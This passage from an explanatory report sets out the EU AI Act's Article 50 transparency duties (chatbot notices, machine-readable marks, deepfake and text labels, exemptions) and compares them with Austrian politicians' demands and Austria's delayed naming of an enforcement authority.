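The provider has to build the interaction notice into the system, and people must receive it by the start of their first exchange. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which systems this covers, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In the Commission's reading, the system must be capable of a two-way exchange with a person, which excludes spam filters. A customer adviser who uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it herself does not have to mention the AI. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, are covered if they deal with people, and must also disclose whom they are acting for.

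Providers can omit the notice where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that she is dealing with AI. RTR's *Information, disclosure and labelling obligations* gives the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as examples. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt, unless the public can use them to report crimes.

If the small town buys a finished chatbot that a software company sells under its own name, the company is the provider and must supply the notice. If the town develops a chatbot, or has one developed, and runs it under its own name, the town is the provider. The cabinet plan had left open whether the supplier or the public office would be responsible.

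The town cannot hide the notice in its terms and conditions. *Fit & proper AI* (Schreiber and Steyer, 2026), a presentation for RTR's AI Service Desk based on the Commission's draft guidelines, also rules out calling the chatbot an "assistant" without further explanation. A greeting that tells residents they are interacting with an AI system would be enough.

### Marks that software can read

Providers must mark sound, images, video and text generated or altered by AI so that software can recognise it. This applies even if the content could not deceive anyone, so a cartoon of a mayor needs a mark although it is not a deepfake. The European Commission excluded computer code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions. It also excluded light editing, such as spellchecking or removing background noise. Summaries must be marked, but translations are exempt.

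The provider must also make a detector available that gives people a result they can understand. Article 50 requires the information to reach people by their first exposure. For machine-readable marks, the Commission interpreted this as the moment when someone wants to check the content and opens the detector, so a viewer who suspects nothing gets no warning from it.

A mark can be lost, damaged or forged, and a forged mark could make a genuine recording look artificial. The Act requires the technical solutions to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible". Robust solutions must work after common changes to a file and under deliberate attack, while interoperable ones must work across different companies' systems. The standard takes account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider does not have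 to use a method that is still experimental, but it cannot use its own limited resources as an excuse. Providers must therefore keep up with good practice, but the Act does not guarantee that every mark will survive.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Schreiber and Steyer, providers that sign it must use electronic signatures and time stamps together with invisible watermarks. Watermarks survive more handling of a file, and signatures make the record of its origin harder to forge. The tool for detecting these marks should generally be free. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply. Other companies have to show this in another way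 and may face more questions from the authorities.

The marking system has two weaknesses besides the marks themselves. There may at first be no common standard for detecting watermarks, so the European Commission allowed providers to use their own detectors for the time being, provided that these work with other companies' detectors. And a platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the AI Act does not oblige it to preserve marks, although the Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to do so. The Digital Services Act may still require the largest platforms to act, as part of their duty to reduce risks.

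Under an amendment to the AI Act, generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The extra time applied only to these marks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that all models launched in the EU after 2 August would support marking and that it was working on watermarks for earlier ones, according to UniSC's *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory*. The transition period ended too recently to judge how many of the older systems comply.

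### A party's fake video of its rival

Suppose a party posts a realistic AI video in which a rival candidate promises to close the local hospital. As the deployer, the party must disclose that the video is artificial by the time people first see it. People must be able to see or hear the label without any special tool, so the party cannot rely on the hidden mark that the provider added. If the party only ordered an advertisement from an agency and had no control over whether the agency used AI, the agency must make the disclosure.

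The code of practice has detailed rules for such labels. Schreiber and Steyer listed a symbol containing the letters "AI", which signatories must build into the content and show long enough for people to notice. In long videos it must reappear at intervals and after advertising breaks. Audio must start with a short announcement. The EU has designed icons for this. UniSC noted that companies may choose another form of label but must still disclose the deepfake.

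The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in them, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The disclosure might appear in a film's credits, for example, if viewers still get the information in time. The European Commission accepts an altered picture as satire if it places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his decisions. The hospital video would not qualify if it looked like a news clip, because the audience has to be able to recognise the satire. The normal rule applies to works that both inform and entertain.

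A label does not make the video legal. The rival can still rely on other laws, such as those protecting her reputation, and a court would assess the video the same way with or without the label.

The Act's definition of "deepfake" refers to content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events, but the Commission also includes content that resembles ones that could plausibly exist. On that reading, the invented "ordinary citizens" in the German campaign of 2025 would probably need labels if they looked like real photographs and voters could take them for genuine supporters. This closes a gap that mattered in practice, but it goes well beyond the usual meaning of "existing", so a party contesting a fine would have a reasonable argument in court.

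### An election report with and without an editor

If a news website publishes a chatbot-written report on an election and nobody has reviewed it, the EU AI Act requires the website to label the report, because it informs the public about a matter of public interest. The same duty covers texts on subjects such as public services, health and the environment, but not private emails or novels.

The website can leave the label off if an editor checks the report. For this exception, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* requires that someone with relevant knowledge examine the substance of the text, or that an editor have real power to change or reject it. Correcting only the spelling is not enough. A person or company must also bear legal responsibility for publishing the text.

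Deployers that sign the code must identify who is responsible for the text. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to the IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The exception may therefore require little new work from an established newspaper. Under the same exception, the small town's newsletter needs no label if a press officer checks the facts in the article about the parking scheme and the town takes editorial responsibility.

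DPA's *EU Commission spells out rules for labelling AI content* (2026) reports that when the code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said Europeans had a right to know whether AI had made or altered what they see, hear or read. The Act gives them much less than that for text. It treats the label mainly as a warning that nobody has checked the content. This is defensible, since a reader harmed by a false report can hold the publisher responsible whoever wrote the first draft. But a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote the article will often not find out. The provider's mark should still be in the text, although an editor's changes may make it harder to detect.

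### A private joke picture

The AI Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes a realistic joke picture of her uncle and sends it to the family does not have to label it. The company behind the image generator must still add a machine-readable mark.

The scope of the exemption is less clear once the picture becomes public. *AI Transparency*, published by heise online, reported that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would have required a label on social platforms for private content that could influence political opinion. The final guidelines instead list deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity as exempt. Sebastian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the University of Vienna, gave a narrower reading, telling the Austrian broadcaster ORF that the exemption ends where somebody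 addresses a wider public or pursues a political purpose.

The Commission's example appears to mean that a private person can post an unlabelled fake video of an election candidate without breaching the AI Act. The same video must be labelled if a volunteer makes it on a party's behalf, because the party is then the deployer. It will be hard to establish which case applies when the account is anonymous. Other laws, including data protection law and the right to one's own image, still apply in both cases.

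### Tursky's demands beside the Act

The table compares the AI Act's duties with the documented demands of Tursky and the cabinet. It leaves out the duty to inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which doesn't concern the labelling of AI-generated content.

| Duty in Article 50 | Who must act | Tursky, 2023–2024 | Cabinet plan of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction notice | Provider | Demanded it in February 2024 | Included, above all for public administration |
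| Machine-readable mark | Provider | No documented demand | Not included |
| Label on deepfakes | Deployer | Named deepfakes as a problem, but pointed to platform law | Not included |
| Label on unreviewed text of public interest | Deployer | No documented demand | Not included |

Tursky's July 2023 demand for a duty to label "any form of artificial intelligence" could cover every row of the table. If he meant it literally, it went further than the Act. The Austrian government now explicitly rejects that approach. In *Pröll* (2026), a press release of 1 August, the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) stressed that the new rules do not require a label every time AI assists with something.

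The press release also introduced the label that the cabinet had planned in 2023. The label first appears on "ida", a chatbot that answers questions about the state's digital identity system, online services and registering a home address. An information button shows which of the Chancellery's four rating categories the system falls into. The Chancellery wants to use the label for other federal AI systems and to set up an advisory office so that ministries apply it consistently.

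On this point the label goes beyond Article 50. But the cabinet had wanted an Austrian rule before the European one, and the government presented the label the day before the EU duties began to apply. Alexander Pröll, the current state secretary for digitalisation and, like Tursky, an ÖVP member, said anyone who talks to AI should know they are doing so. Tursky had made much the same demand two and a half years earlier.

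### Rules without an Austrian authority

Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, with some allowance for smaller firms. National authorities are responsible for most enforcement. According to the European Commission, its AI Office is responsible only for certain systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. The office can therefore supervise the marks that a major AI company puts on its images, but an Austrian authority would normally deal with a party in Innsbruck that posts an unlabelled deepfake.

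Austria missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities. Zorba, who had appealed to the parties in 2024, is now in opposition with the Greens. In April 2026 he asked the chancellor why Austria had not named them. Stocker (2026) replied on 2 June that ministries were still coordinating a draft law, which would also contain the rules on penalties. He could not yet give final figures for staff or money. Germany had its authority in place four days before the duties applied.

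 Its Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network regulator, became the supervisory authority and the office for complaints on 29 July.

The next day, in Die Grünen's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), Zorba complained that Austria had nobody to enforce the rules. The duties still bind Austrian companies and public offices. People also have a right to complain to a national authority about breaches, as RTR's *FAQ* explains, but that right is of little use without one. The AI Service Desk, which Tursky had expected to take on this role, still provides only information and advice.

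On 21 November 2026 Pröll said the government was in the final stages of "intensive negotiations" and that he was confident of setting up a complaints office by the end of the year. People would be able to report missing AI labels there, among other things. News.at's *Pröll* (2026) reported that the coalition parties had disagreed about the office's basic structure. Pröll wanted to avoid several authorities with overlapping responsibilities, while the liberal NEOS, one of the ÖVP's two coalition partners, called for a single authority for all digital matters.
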